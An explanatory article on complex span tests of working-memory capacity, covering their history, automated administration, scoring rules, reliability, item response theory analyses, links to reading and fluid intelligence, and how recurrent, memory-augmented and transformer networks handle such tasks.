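# Complex span tasks: measuring working-memory capacity in people and in neural networks

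## Working memory and the tests built to measure it

A complex span task is a memory test in which a person tries to remember a short list while repeatedly doing something else. Psychologists have used these tests since 1980 to estimate how much people can keep in mind while they are busy thinking, and AI researchers have given versions of them to neural networks since 2018. The best-known is operation span, which mixes words with sums. In each trial, the person reads a series of lines, each containing a sum and a word. They read each line once, answer the sum with yes or no, say the word to themselves, and go on to the next line without looking back.

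- Is (3 × 1) − 1 = 3? JOB
- Is (10 / 2) + 1 = 6? ANT
- Is (8 / 4) − 1 = 1? CAKE
- Is (3 × 3) + 1 = 12? JAIL
- Is (4 × 3) + 2 = 14? SEA

You can now cover the lines and try to write down the five words in order. The correct answers to the sums are no, yes, yes, no, yes. The arithmetic is deliberately easy, but each sum interrupts you just when you want to repeat the words.

Psychologists take the number of words a person recalls as a sign of *working-memory capacity*. *Working memory* is the system that keeps a small amount of information available while a person is using it. In *Measuring Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity and Attention Control*, Burgoyne, Martin and colleagues use "working memory" for the system and "working-memory capacity" for a measurement of how well a particular person can use it. Capacity in this sense is always a comparison between people based on test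 scores, not a direct count of slots in memory.

### Storing a list, and storing it while working

In the conference talk *Working-Memory Capacity as a Unitary Attentional Construct*, Kane compared the five lines above with two other tests that use the same five words. In word span, a person sees JOB, ANT, CAKE, JAIL, SEA and repeats them in order, with nothing in between. In reading span, each word comes after a sentence, so JOB follows a sentence about a tiger leaping to a ridge. All three tests require recalling the same list in order and differ only in the work the person does during the list.

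Word span is a *simple span* test, in which a person recalls a list in order with nothing else to do. The most familiar simple span test is forward digit span, in which someone reads out digits at about one per second and the listener repeats them. Operation span and reading span are *complex span* tests, in which the items to remember alternate with another task, called the *processing task*. In the trial above, the processing task is checking the sums, and the *set size*, the number of items to remember before recall, is five. Operation span sets usually contain three to seven pairs of an equation and a letter, according to HED's *Operation Span Task*, an entry in a catalogue that accompanies a standard for labelling experimental data.

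The definition does not require words or numbers. In symmetry span, people judge whether a black-and-white pattern is symmetrical about its vertical axis and remember where red squares appeared in a grid. In counting span, they count shapes on a series of displays and remember the totals.

The distinction between holding information and working with it goes back to a model of working memory that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974. As Burgoyne and colleagues describe it, the model has one store for speech and sound (the phonological loop), one for images (the visuospatial sketchpad), and a central executive that coordinates the flow of information between them. Simple span tasks mostly load a store. Complex span tasks are designed to load a store and the executive together by making a person switch repeatedly between the list and the sums.

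### Why Daneman and Carpenter gave up on simple span

Researchers wanted such a test to study reading. To understand the sentence "Although the doctor was playing golf, he still checked his phone often", a reader has to remember "the doctor" long enough to connect "he" to it. Understanding a paragraph requires the same kind of memory over longer stretches. If reading depends on short-term storage in this way, people who can store more should read better.

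Burgoyne and colleagues recount many studies in which simple span, measured by tests such as digit span and word span, was nearly unrelated to comprehension, except in samples of young children or severely impaired readers. By 1982 the psychologist Robert Crowder was urging colleagues to drop the idea of short-term memory altogether.

Meredyth Daneman and Patricia Carpenter argued in *Individual Differences in Working Memory and Reading* (1980) that digit-repetition tests were inadequate because they measure storage alone, while a reader must parse the next clause while remembering the last one. They therefore created the reading span test. People read a set of sentences aloud from index cards and then tried to recall the final word of each. In some versions they also judged whether each sentence was true. In a listening version, they heard the sentences instead of reading them.

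Scores on both new tests predicted verbal SAT scores (the SAT is an American college admission exam) and two more direct measures of comprehension: retrieving facts from a passage and working out whom a pronoun referred to. In the same work, word span and digit span did not predict comprehension. Simple span is still useful, though. The battery in *Validating an Online Portuguese Battery to Measure Working Memory Capacity* uses digit span to measure plain storage, partly because a meta-analysis found that digit span predicted reasoning well.

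One objection to the 1980 result is that the reading span test itself involves reading. A fluent reader spends less effort on each sentence and so has more to spare for remembering the final words. On this account, the test predicts reading because it measures reading skill, and a person's "capacity" would differ between sentences and chess. Conway (1996), in *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity*, discussed this as the task-specific hypothesis and argued for a general capacity instead.

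### Turner and Engle's sums

In *Is Working Memory Capacity Task Dependent?* (1989), Marilyn Turner and Randall Engle tested whether reading span predicts reading comprehension only because the test itself involves reading. They kept the words to remember but replaced the sentences with arithmetic, creating a test called operation span. Its scores also predicted reading comprehension, which suggests that reading span does more than sample reading ability.

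That is good evidence against the pure task-specific account, though the test still involved language because the items to remember were words. Reading skill probably does contribute. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis of 77 studies in which complex span predicted comprehension better than simple span did, and complex span tests with verbal material predicted it best. They attribute this to language processing that the span and reading tests share.

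A harder test is to remove language from the span task completely and see whether the same people still score highest. Early results conflicted. Priti Shah and Akira Miyake (1996) found a correlation of only 0.23 between a verbal complex span test and a spatial one (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), which suggested separate capacities for words and for space. Kane objected that the samples were tiny (54, 30 and 30 people), that most participants were students at Carnegie Mellon, a selective university, and that there was only one test of each kind. He argued that when everyone in a sample is able, most of the general differences between people disappear, and the differences that remain are in specialized skills.

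Kane and his collaborators, Engle among them, tested 236 people from three universities and two cities, with three tests of each kind. They compared the average correlation between two tests of the same material (both verbal or both spatial) with the average across materials:

| | Same material | Different material |
|---|---|---|
| Simple span | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Complex span | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Whether a person was remembering words or places mattered a good deal in simple span tests, which use plain lists, but much less in complex span tests, which add a processing task between the items. In a factor analysis, all six complex span tests fell on one factor, while the verbal and spatial simple span tests fell on two separate factors.

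Kane's sample may have been biased by its wide range of ability, which pushes up every correlation, but the same people's scores on simple span tests still split by material. Complex span therefore seems to measure something fairly general plus a smaller part specific to the material. Engle's group takes a position on the separate question of what the general part is, arguing that it is mainly *attention control*, a person's ability to keep to a goal despite competing material.

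In the original 1980 reading span test, people had to remember the last word of each sentence, so understanding the sentence could help them recall it. *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?* describes a later version in which a person judges whether a sentence makes sense and remembers an unrelated letter printed underneath. In one example, the police stop a man for crossing the sky at a red light, and the correct answer is no. Using an unrelated letter cleanly separates storage from processing.

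### Distraction, interruption and two neighbouring tests

*Differential Effects of Interruptions and Distractions on Working Memory Processes* (Zickerick, Thönes and colleagues, 2020) uses *distraction* for intervening material that a person should ignore, such as background noise, and *interruption* for intervening material that demands a response, such as a phone call. In its experiment, people saw a stream of numbers and decided whether each number, or in the harder blocks the sum of the last two, was odd or even. Occasionally a single letter appeared instead. People had to ignore the letter in some blocks and press a key in response to it in others, so a distraction and an interruption could look nearly the same on screen.

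By this definition, the processing task in complex span is an interruption. Someone who skips the sums and rehearses the words instead is taking a test closer to simple span with noise.

Interruptions generally impair working memory more than distractions do. In the online experiment reported in *Shielding working-memory representations from temporally predictable external interference*, people reproduced an orientation from memory after a delay. Both kinds of interference during the delay made them less accurate, but the effect of an interruption was about twice that of a distraction (standardised effects of 0.90 and 0.44). Zickerick and colleagues expected the same pattern but did not find it. Neither kind of interference hurt performance in their harder blocks, and people did better just after a distraction than before one. Only sixteen participants remained after exclusions, and they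 knew before each block which kind of letter was coming, which may have let them prepare.

Jayram, Bouhadjar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Remember, Forget, and Ignore using Attention Control in Memory*, applied the distinction to neural networks. The network receives a stream in which items to store alternate with other items. In the Ignore task, it should skip the other items. In the operation span task, it must transform each of the other items and output the result immediately, then reproduce the stored list at the end.

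Two more tests often appear alongside complex span. In *n-back*, a person watches a stream of items and says whether each one matches the item n steps earlier, so in 2-back the correct answer for the last letter of R, M, F, M is yes. In *backward digit span*, a person hears a list of digits and repeats it in reverse, so 7, 2, 9 becomes 9, 2, 7. Some researchers count backward digit span as a measure of complex working memory, as in *Musical training, bilingualism, and executive function*. But it does not alternate the digits with a processing task, so it is not a complex span test in the sense used here.

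### Three kinds of network

What a neural network must do in a span test depends on what happens to an item after the network reads it, which differs among three relevant designs.

A *recurrent network* reads one item at a time and carries forward a fixed-size list of numbers, its state. At step t it computes a new state from the old one and the new item:

$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

Here x is the input, h the state, and f a function that the network learns in training. The network receives each item only once, so to produce JOB at the end of the trial, some trace of JOB must remain in h through the four sums that follow it. The size of h stays the same however long the list is. The best-known recurrent design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), adds learned gates that control how much of the old state the network keeps at each step and how much it overwrites.

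A *memory-augmented network* has a separate store as well, an array of slots that it can write to and read from. Jayram and colleagues built one and called it Differentiable Working Memory. Its controller is a network that handles the input, and a set of weights over the slots marks the current position in the store. At each step the network

1. reads from the current position,
2. combines what it read with the new input,
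3. erases or writes at that position,
4. moves the weights, either along to a neighbouring slot or back to a position that it bookmarked earlier.

With this equipment there is an easy way to do operation span: write each word to its own slot, do the sum somewhere else, and go back to the bookmark. Training has to find that strategy, since nobody programs it in. (The "attention control" in the paper's title is the name for this steering of weights over slots. It borrows the psychologists' term for a human ability, but it is a mechanism in a piece of software.)

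A *transformer*, the design behind today's large language models, keeps the text itself. Each time it produces a token, which is a word or a piece of one, it computes weights over all the tokens in its *context window*. Machine-learning researchers call these weights attention. The context window is the text the model can read at that step, including its own earlier output. In practice, the software saves intermediate results to avoid redoing the whole computation, but the effect is the same as rereading all of that text for every new token.

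A transformer still has JOB in its context window when it has to recall it, like a person who takes the test at the top of this section with the five lines uncovered. That person can still copy a word from the wrong line or lose the order, but these are failures to find the right item among the others and need not involve forgetting. Text that falls outside the window is lost, but the whole five-line trial takes only about a hundred tokens, and current models have windows of hundreds of thousands.

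## Giving a complex span test to people and scoring it

Most of the procedure for giving a complex span test is meant to keep the lines of sums and words covered and to stop people from using the time meant for the sums to repeat the words. If people could look back at the lines, they would hardly need to remember anything.

For 25 years, an experimenter usually gave the test in person, sitting with each participant, listening to the answers and bringing up the next sum as soon as the participant had read the previous word, to leave no spare time. In *An automated version of the operation span task*, Unsworth, Heitz and Schrock (2005) replaced the experimenter with a program that a person can work through alone with a mouse. Randall Engle's laboratory at Georgia Tech lets other researchers download the program and related tests, which helped make them standard in the field.

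### A session of the automated operation span

Richmond, Burnett and colleagues (2021) gave the standard version to 1,685 people, most of them psychology students. Their paper, *Performance on the processing portion of complex working memory span tasks*, describes it in enough detail to follow step by step.

Practice has three stages. People start by recalling letters with no sums in between, so that they learn how the recall screen works before anything depends on it. Next they do sums alone, and then both together, as in the real test. During the sums-only stage the program also times each person, and it uses those times to set a personal limit:

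$$\text{limit} = \text{mean time} + 2.5 \times \text{standard deviation}$$

Someone who takes 3 seconds per sum on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, gets a limit of 5 seconds, which is the mean plus 2.5 standard deviations. A generous limit for everybody would give people who calculate quickly time to repeat the letters, and a tight one would cut slower people off partway through sums they could do. The formula has the weakness of giving extra time to people who are erratic during practice. With a standard deviation of 1.6 seconds, the same person would get 7 seconds.

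In the test itself, a sum such as (6 × 0) + 1 = ? appears. The person works it out and clicks, and a new screen then shows a number, which the person marks true or false. Because the number stays hidden until the click, people need to have their own answer in mind. If they do not click within their time limit, the program records a time-out error. A letter then appears for one second, and the next sum follows.

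The sum comes before the letter, so recall starts right after the last letter of a set. Richmond and colleagues cite work by Debraise and colleagues (2020) in which people scored higher with the sum first than with the letter first.

The test has three sets of each size from three to seven, for a total of 15 sets, 75 sums and 75 letters. The program shuffles the order of the sets, so a person who has just seen the third letter of a set cannot tell whether recall comes next or after up to four more sums.

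At recall, a grid shows 12 letters and the person clicks the ones from the set in order. There is no typing or time limit, so slow hand movements don't lower the score, and a blind guess at one position is right only about once in 12 tries. The screen also has a "blank" button for a forgotten letter, which keeps the later letters in their correct positions. If the set was F, K, P, T and the person has forgotten the K, they can enter F, blank, P, T and get three letters in their correct positions, whereas entering F, P, T would get only one.

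As a last safeguard after the session, many researchers discard the data of anyone who got fewer than 85 percent of the sums right, which means fewer than 64 in a test of 75. The score comes from the letters alone, so without this rule a person could click "true" for every sum and spend the session rehearsing the letters.

### Reading, symmetry and rotation span

The other standard tests have the same three practice stages and also alternate judgements with items to remember, but they use different judgements and items.

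| Test | What people judge | What they remember | Set sizes | Sets | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation span | Whether an answer to a sum is correct | A letter | 3 to 7 | 15 | 75 |
| Reading span | Whether a sentence makes sense | A letter | 3 to 7 | 15 | 75 |
| Symmetry span | Whether an 8 × 8 pattern is symmetrical | A red square's place in a 4 × 4 grid | 2 to 5 | 12 | 42 |
| Rotation span | Whether a rotated letter is normal or mirror-reversed | An arrow's direction and length | 2 to 5 | 12 | 42 |

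The reading span sentences have 10 to 15 words. The test's designers made the nonsensical ones by replacing a single word, as in a sentence about a young pencil that keeps his eyes closed. Most of a nonsensical sentence is fine, so a person has to read to the end to be sure. In symmetry span, each red square stays on screen for 650 milliseconds and can be in any of 16 places. An arrow also has 16 forms (eight directions and two lengths).

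Tests with the same name can differ. In the downloadable reading span test described on Engle Lab's *Standard Versions* page, people remember words, as in the 1980 original, while Richmond and colleagues used letters. Researchers comparing reading span scores between laboratories have to check which version people took.

### Four ways to count the letters

Researchers have counted recalled letters in several ways, and the choice can change how people rank. In a 2005 methodological review and user's guide, Andrew Conway and colleagues described four scoring rules that combine two choices. The first choice is how to score a set that a person recalls only in part. *Partial-credit* scoring counts every item recalled in its correct position, while *all-or-nothing* scoring counts a set only if all of it is right. The second choice is how much weight to give long sets. *Unit* scoring weights all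 sets equally, while *load* scoring weights each set by its number of items.

Write $n_i$ for the size of set $i$, $c_i$ for the number of items that the person recalled in position, and $N$ for the number of sets. The partial-credit unit score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{n_i}$$

and the partial-credit load score is simply the sum of all the $c_i$. For the all-or-nothing versions, replace $c_i$ with zero wherever it is smaller than $n_i$.

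Anna and Ben each complete three sets, which contain 3, 4 and 5 letters. Anna recalls 3, 3 and 2 letters in the correct positions. Her proportions correct are 1, 0.75 and 0.40, which average 0.72. Only one of her sets is perfect, so her mean all-or-nothing score is 0.33. Ben recalls the two shorter sets perfectly and nothing from the longest, so he scores 0.67 by both methods.

| Rule | Anna (3, 3, 2) | Ben (3, 4, 0) |
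|---|---|---|
| Partial-credit unit | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| All-or-nothing unit | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Partial-credit load | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| All-or-nothing load | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Anna scores slightly higher under both partial-credit rules and much lower under both all-or-nothing rules. The rules should agree much more often over a full test of 15 sets than over these three. But all-or-nothing scoring always treats a near miss the same as a blank, and a test of only 12 or 15 sets doesn't provide much information to begin with. Partial-credit load, the score out of 75 or 42 in the earlier table, is now the most common choice, according to *An item response theory approach to the measurement of working memory capacity* (Navarro, Hao and colleagues, 2023).

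Even specialists confuse the names. Navarro and colleagues correctly define the load score as the sum of recalled items, but their example shows the unit score, with a person getting 1, 0.5, 0.75 and so on for each set, for a total of 9.9 out of 12. Their analysis used the load score, so the mistake doesn't affect it, but a reader who copied the example would calculate the unit score instead. Researchers who report "partial credit" should state whether long sets count for more.

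### Reliability, and what a shorter test loses

A reliable test ranks people in about the same order despite chance variation in their scores. Researchers usually estimate reliability from a single session by checking how well parts of the test agree. They may correlate one half with the other (split-half reliability) or use a related statistic, Cronbach's alpha. For both, a value of 1 means the scores contain no random error.

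Unsworth and colleagues found an alpha of 0.78 for the automated operation span. Navarro and colleagues found split-half reliabilities of 0.88 for operation span, 0.87 for symmetry span, 0.80 for rotation span and 0.79 for reading span. These split-half reliabilities imply that noise accounts for 12 to 21 percent of the variation in scores. The scores are therefore precise enough for comparing groups or measuring correlations in a large sample, but rather imprecise for assessing one person.

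Two versions of a test can each be internally consistent and still measure different things. Bailey (2012), in *Computer-paced versus experimenter-paced working memory span tasks*, reports that the automated operation span correlated at only 0.45 with the traditional version. Noise lowers any correlation, and the usual correction divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both versions have a reliability of 0.78, the corrected figure is about 0.58, still well short of 1. In Bailey's own comparison, with 125 students, experimenter-paced and computer-paced span tests overlapped, but each also measured something the other did not.

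A standard test is three blocks, each containing one set of every size, so the obvious way to save time is to drop blocks. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the cost. If a test has reliability $r$ and one keeps a fraction $k$ of it, the new reliability is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Giving only one of the three blocks lowers reliability from 0.88 to 0.71 for an operation span test and from 0.79 to 0.56 for a reading span test.

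That is a problem for a single test, but Jeffrey Foster and colleagues studied a battery of several in *Shortened complex span tasks can reliably measure working memory capacity* (2015). All three blocks contributed about equally to the measurement. When they cut the trials of the whole battery by two thirds, the shortened battery still accounted for 90 percent of the variance in the full battery's measurement of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems. A short session is better spread over several tests. One block each of operation, symmetry and rotation span comes to 13 sets, fewer than the 15 in a full operation span, and covers three kinds of material.

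Engle Lab's *Shortened Versions* offers two designs. In one, the researcher chooses how many of the three blocks to run. The other, by Oswald and colleagues (2015), has two blocks and leaves out the longest sets. *Ultra brief assessment of working memory capacity* reports three studies of much shorter versions of operation, symmetry and rotation span, adapted for smartphones so that people can take them repeatedly in daily life.

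### Why the standard sets separate able people poorly

Leaving out the longest sets is a risky economy when the participants are students at a selective university, because for them the short sets are nearly a formality. Christopher Draheim and colleagues (2018), and later Navarro and colleagues, showed this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate how hard each item of a test is and how able each person is, on one common scale. Here the "item" is a whole set. In the model that Navarro and colleagues used, the probability that a person of ability $\theta$ recalls exactly $k$ items from a set of size $p$ is

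$$P(k \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} a(\theta - b_j)\right)}{\sum_{m=0}^{p}\exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m} a(\theta - b_j)\right)}$$

An empty sum counts as zero. Ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each threshold $b_j$ is the ability at which a person is as likely to recall $j$ items as $j-1$, and $a$ sets how sharply the odds change with ability. A set's difficulty is the average of its thresholds, and a person whose ability equals it can expect to recall roughly half the set.

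Most sets had negative difficulties, so people of below-average ability could expect at least half marks on them. The hardest sets in operation span, those of seven letters, had a difficulty of about −0.5. In reading span, even the longest sets were below −0.7. Only the sets of five in the two spatial tests had positive difficulties, about 0.05 for symmetry span and 0.24 for rotation span.

According to the formula and the published estimates for symmetry span, an average person should recall a mean of 1.8 squares from a set of two, and someone one standard deviation better should recall 1.9. For a set of five, the expected means are 2.3 and 3.7. The long set therefore separates the two people by about 1.4 squares, and the short one by 0.1.

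The sets in operation span also became easier as the session went on. The difficulty of a set of seven fell from −0.31 in the first block to −0.60 in the third. Reading span became easier too, but by less, and the two spatial tests did not. Navarro and colleagues suspect practice, or a strategy that people develop during the test, since letters are easy to repeat under one's breath or string together. They recommend a spatial test for anyone who can give only one test.

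This advice rests on less independent evidence than it appears to. The operation and symmetry span scores that Navarro and colleagues analysed came from data that Draheim and colleagues had published, so the two studies agree about operation span partly because they examined the same Georgia Tech participants. The reading and rotation span scores came from a separate group of 261 people, mostly graduate students in California. Both groups probably included few people of low capacity. The same sets might separate people quite well in a clinic or among older adults, where fewer people would score near the maximum.

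High-ability groups need longer sets. Draheim and colleagues added larger set sizes and found that the extended tests separated people better in the upper range, especially from about half a standard deviation above the mean. Navarro and colleagues also suggest replacing some middle-sized spatial sets, which provide little information about anyone, with more short and long ones. The short sets would identify people who are tired or not trying, and the long ones would rank the rest.

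### Neglected sums, rehearsal and written notes

People can most easily raise their scores without remembering more by rehearsing the letters when they should be calculating. How easy this is depends on who controls the pace, and Bailey distinguishes three arrangements. In a self-paced test, people press a button when they are ready for the next sum. In an experimenter-paced test, they also take the time they need for each sum, but an experimenter sits beside them and moves them on as soon as they answer. In a computer-paced test, the program allows a set time.

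Self-paced tests do badly. Friedman and Miyake (2004), whose study Bailey recounts, gave people reading span both ways. People took longer over the sentences when they controlled the pace, and the longer they took, the more words they recalled, which suggests that they were using the extra time to rehearse. The experimenter-paced scores were related to reading comprehension and the self-paced ones were not, until the researchers allowed for reading time. The pace can apparently turn a complex span test back into something close to simple span. (Why the free time helps so much is a matter for theories of forgetting.)

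Having a computer control the timing does not solve this completely. In Bailey's computer-paced tests, everyone had 4 seconds for each sum or sentence, and the word to remember appeared only when that time was up, so anyone who answered in 2 seconds had 2 seconds left over. The automated operation span avoids this because a click brings up the next screen immediately. But its time limit covers only the screen with the sum, not the true-or-false screen that follows. Richmond and colleagues point out that a shrewd participant can click ahead and keep thinking on the second screen, so they added up the time on both screens when they analysed speed. Limiting the time on both screens would prevent this.

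An experimenter in the room also notices when someone stops trying to do the sums. Automated tests let one researcher test many people at once, in a room full of students or on laptops at home, but the program can only record their answers.

People tested at home can also write the letters down on paper. Each letter is on screen for a second, which is long enough to write it down, and the recall screen has no time limit. Checking the sums doesn't catch this, because people who write down the letters have nothing to remember and can give the sums their full attention. Their sums and recall would both be excellent, just like those of a person with high capacity. Red squares and arrows should be harder to jot down in the time, though not impossible. Hicks, Foster and Engle, in *Measuring working memory capacity on the web*, ran four experiments on whether online testing can give valid estimates,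 and looked at how complex span scores relate to fluid intelligence in the laboratory and on the web. A check of that kind can show that an online sample behaves sensibly as a whole, but the sample could still include a few note-takers.

### Whether the sums should count

People who meet the 85 percent rule on the processing task are scored on their letters alone, and their sums have no further effect on the score. Richmond and colleagues examined the effects of this rule using operation span data from their 1,685 people and similar data from more than 1,000 people each for symmetry and reading span.

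The rule removed between 10 and 17 percent of participants, disproportionately those with low recall. In operation span, people below the cut-off recalled about 13 fewer letters out of 75 than people above it. The gap was about the same in reading span and about 7 squares out of 42 in symmetry span. All three differences are large, close to a standard deviation.

That result is strange if the rule mainly catches people who skip the sums to rehearse, since rehearsing should raise their recall. The people it removes seem to be poor at both parts of the test. Some of them presumably weren't trying at either, which would produce the same gap, and the comparison alone isn't enough to distinguish them from people who tried hard and have low capacity. Richmond and colleagues think that the rule discards many people who tried hard and have low capacity, and so biases a sample toward high scorers.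 A study of how working-memory capacity relates to anything else then loses much of the lower end of the scale.

They suggest several more lenient cut-offs. One is 50 percent correct, below which a person has probably misunderstood the task. Another is the score that a guesser would beat less than 5 percent of the time, which is 26 correct, or 61.9 percent, for the 42 judgements in symmetry span. For the 75 judgements in the other two tests, the review copy of their paper gives 69 percent, which looks like an error. The cut-off should be lower for a longer test, because a guesser's percentage varies less, and the same calculation gives 45 of 75, or 60 percent. Researchers could also remove people who score 2 or 2.5 standard deviations below their sample's average, or whose times are impossibly short (under 200 milliseconds, say). Richmond and colleagues also propose a minimum for recall,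 such as at least one perfect set at the smallest size, to catch people who are not trying at all.

Many laboratories had already stopped enforcing the 85 percent rule, and Đokić and colleagues (2018) found that leaving it out did not change the tests' measurement properties. Dropping it seems justified to me only in supervised sessions with willing students. Online, nobody can see who has stopped calculating, so some check on the sums is still useful.

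Performance on the sums may still be informative after a person has met the accuracy requirement, but earlier results were mixed. In some studies, young adults who were quicker and more accurate on the processing task also recalled more, and in others there was no relation. In the larger samples of Richmond and colleagues, time-outs and wrong answers together accounted for 12 to 15 percent of the variation in recall scores, depending on the test. Speed accounted for only about 3 to 5 percent, even when each person's spread of response times was described in detail. Speed during practice barely predicted recall, with correlations between −0.02 and −0.13.

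Accuracy on the sums is related to recall, but the two are far from identical. Unsworth, Redick and colleagues (2009) found that accuracy and speed on the processing task each helped predict fluid intelligence beyond what the recall score predicted. Nobody in this debate wants to add sums and letters into one total, which would let fast arithmetic make up for forgotten letters. Richmond and colleagues recommend reporting processing errors and times beside the recall score, since the program already records them.

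## What a person's score predicts, and how well

Researchers cannot directly measure how much a person's working memory holds, so they have no true value to check a span score against. Instead, they check whether people who do well on the test also do well on other tests of the general ability to keep information available, and on activities that should depend on that ability, such as following a difficult paragraph. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. For complex span, most of the evidence consists of correlations across people.

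Suppose you know that someone scored in the upper half on one test, and you guess that they also scored in the upper half on another. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, you will be right 50 percent of the time when the correlation is 0, about 58 percent when it is 0.25, about 67 percent when it is 0.5, and about 75 percent when it is 0.7. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the two tests have in common, so two tests with a correlation of 0.5 share 25 percent of their variance.

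### Why three tests are better than one

A score on any one span test reflects other skills as well as working memory. Engle, Laughlin and colleagues (1999) pointed out in *Working Memory, Short-Term Memory, and General Fluid Intelligence* that recall also depends on how people group the items, how they rehearse, and how well they know the words. Skill at the processing task matters too. A student who is good at sums has a small advantage in operation span, but in symmetry span the advantage goes to someone who is good at spotting patterns.

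With several tests, researchers can estimate the general part from what the tests have in common. They call such an estimate a *latent variable*, or factor, because nobody observes it directly. In the simplest model, a person's standardised score on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i F + e_i$$

Here F is the factor, $\lambda_i$ (the test's *loading*) is the correlation between the test and the factor, and $e_i$ is everything else that affects the score, including luck and skills specific to the test. If the $e_i$ terms of two tests are uncorrelated, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings.

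Burgoyne, Frank and Macnamara (2024), in *Which “working memory” are we talking about?*, gave symmetry, rotation and reading span to 1,272 people aged 18 to 39, from five American universities and the Cleveland area. Symmetry and rotation span correlated at 0.57, symmetry and reading span at 0.39, and rotation and reading span at 0.33. That makes three equations with three unknown loadings. For symmetry span the solution is

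$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}} = \frac{0.57 \times 0.39}{0.33} \approx 0.67$$

so the loading is 0.82. The same calculation gives 0.69 for rotation span and 0.48 for reading span. Burgoyne and colleagues found almost the same loadings (0.82, 0.69 and 0.47) in an analysis that also included two n-back tests.

 With only two tests there would be one equation for two unknowns, and with one test there would be nothing to solve.

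Given these loadings, the factor accounts for about two thirds of the variance in symmetry span and less than a quarter of the variance in reading span. Reading span had only six sets, and a programming error made their sizes random, which probably explains part of its low loading. But symmetry and rotation span also share a spatial skill, which the model cannot separate from general ability, so the factor is probably weighted towards spatial memory. Using three tests of one kind would make this problem worse, so researchers try to use tests with different materials.

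The Spearman–Brown formula also shows the benefit of combining different tests. If all complex span tests correlated with each other at 0.43, the average for these three, then 43 percent of the variance in one test's scores would reflect what the tests share. For the total score on three tests, the figure would be 69 percent. Making operation span three times as long would reduce the random error in its score, but the score would still depend partly on arithmetic skill.

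### Reading comprehension

In the first experiment of Daneman and Carpenter's original study, 20 students' reading spans correlated at 0.59 with their verbal SAT scores, 0.72 with their accuracy on questions about facts in a passage, and 0.90 with their accuracy in working out whom a pronoun referred to. Twenty people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.59 runs from about 0.20 to 0.82.

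Daneman and Philip Merikle (1996) later pooled 77 studies with 6,179 participants. Tests that combined verbal storage with processing, such as reading span, had an average correlation of 0.41 with general comprehension tests and 0.52 with tests of specific skills, such as finding a pronoun's referent. For verbal simple span, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.40. Complex span was therefore still the better predictor, though by a smaller margin than earlier work had found, and simple span did predict comprehension. Complex span tests that used arithmetic also predicted comprehension well, as Turner and Engle had found.

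The link is weaker still for a second language. *Working memory and second language comprehension and production* (Linck, Osthus and colleagues) combined 748 results from 79 samples with 3,707 people and estimated a correlation of 0.255 between working memory and how well people process and use a second language. *Exploring the potential of content-embedded working memory capacity tasks* (Zalbidea and Issa, 2025) reviewed 68 studies of second-language reading and found that about 69 percent used reading span and almost 15 percent used operation span. Several scholars have warned against using reading span alone, since its processing task is itself reading.

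Zalbidea and Issa study a different kind of test, in which people work on the same items they have to remember. In the ABCD task, a person reads that A comes after B, then that D comes before C, and finally that the first pair comes after the second. The answer is DCBA. Two earlier studies they describe found that such tests predicted reading comprehension and inductive reasoning better than complex span did, and their own preliminary results showed an advantage for these tests in some comparisons.

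That might be because reading and reasoning require people to use what they remember, while the letters in operation span have nothing to do with the sums. But the ABCD task is also a small reasoning puzzle, so it may correlate with reasoning tests partly because both involve reasoning, just as reading span may correlate with reading partly because it involves reading.

### Fluid intelligence

Predicting fluid intelligence is a harder test for complex span, because the usual measures of fluid intelligence involve little language and no obvious memorising. In Raven's matrices, for example, a person chooses the piece that completes a grid of abstract patterns.

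Engle and colleagues gave 133 students at the University of South Carolina three complex span tests (operation, reading and counting span) and three simple span tests with words. They measured fluid intelligence in a separate session, sometimes a month or more later, with Raven's matrices and a similar test by Cattell. Because the sessions were separate, students having a bad day cannot explain the correlations between memory and intelligence scores. The students varied widely in ability, with verbal SAT scores from 300 to 800.

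Their reasoning was a subtraction. They assumed that

working-memory capacity = short-term storage + attention control + measurement error

and that simple span mostly measures the storage. If one removes from the complex span factor everything that it shares with the simple span factor, the remainder should be mostly attention control. The two factors correlated at 0.68, so they overlapped a great deal. The complex span factor still predicted fluid intelligence with simple span held constant (a standardised coefficient of 0.49), and the simple span factor added nothing detectable once complex span was held constant.

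Kane, Hambrick and colleagues (2004) also examined reasoning in the 236 people whose verbal and spatial span scores they compared in *The Generality of Working Memory Capacity*. Complex span predicted fluid intelligence strongly, and reasoning specific to verbal or spatial material less strongly. Simple span showed the opposite pattern.

Both results fit the idea that complex span measures attention control, but subtraction alone cannot show that it does. What remains is whatever the complex span tests share with each other but not with simple span. That could include skill at switching between two tasks, which may or may not be the same as attention control.

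### How strong is the link?

In 2005 Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle published a meta-analysis of 86 samples, partly in response to claims that working memory and general intelligence were nearly identical. After correcting for measurement error, they estimated a correlation of 0.479 between the two, or 23 percent shared variance.

Two groups of critics replied in the same journal. Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway agreed that the two abilities were distinct but thought the estimate was much too low. They reanalysed 14 data sets covering more than 3,100 young adults, using latent variables, and found a median correlation of 0.72 between working-memory capacity and fluid intelligence or reasoning, meaning the two share about half their variance. Klaus Oberauer and colleagues reanalysed Ackerman's own correlations with a latent-variable model and got 0.85.

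Much of the gap comes from what each side correlated. The correlations that Burgoyne and colleagues published for three complex span tests and four tests of fluid intelligence make this easy to see, because the same 1,272 people yield very different answers:

| What one correlates | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One complex span test with one fluid intelligence test (average of the 12 pairs) | 0.29 |
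| The same, after correcting each pair for unreliability | 0.41 |
| Total of three complex span tests with total of four fluid intelligence tests | 0.49 |
| Complex span factor with fluid intelligence factor | 0.66 |

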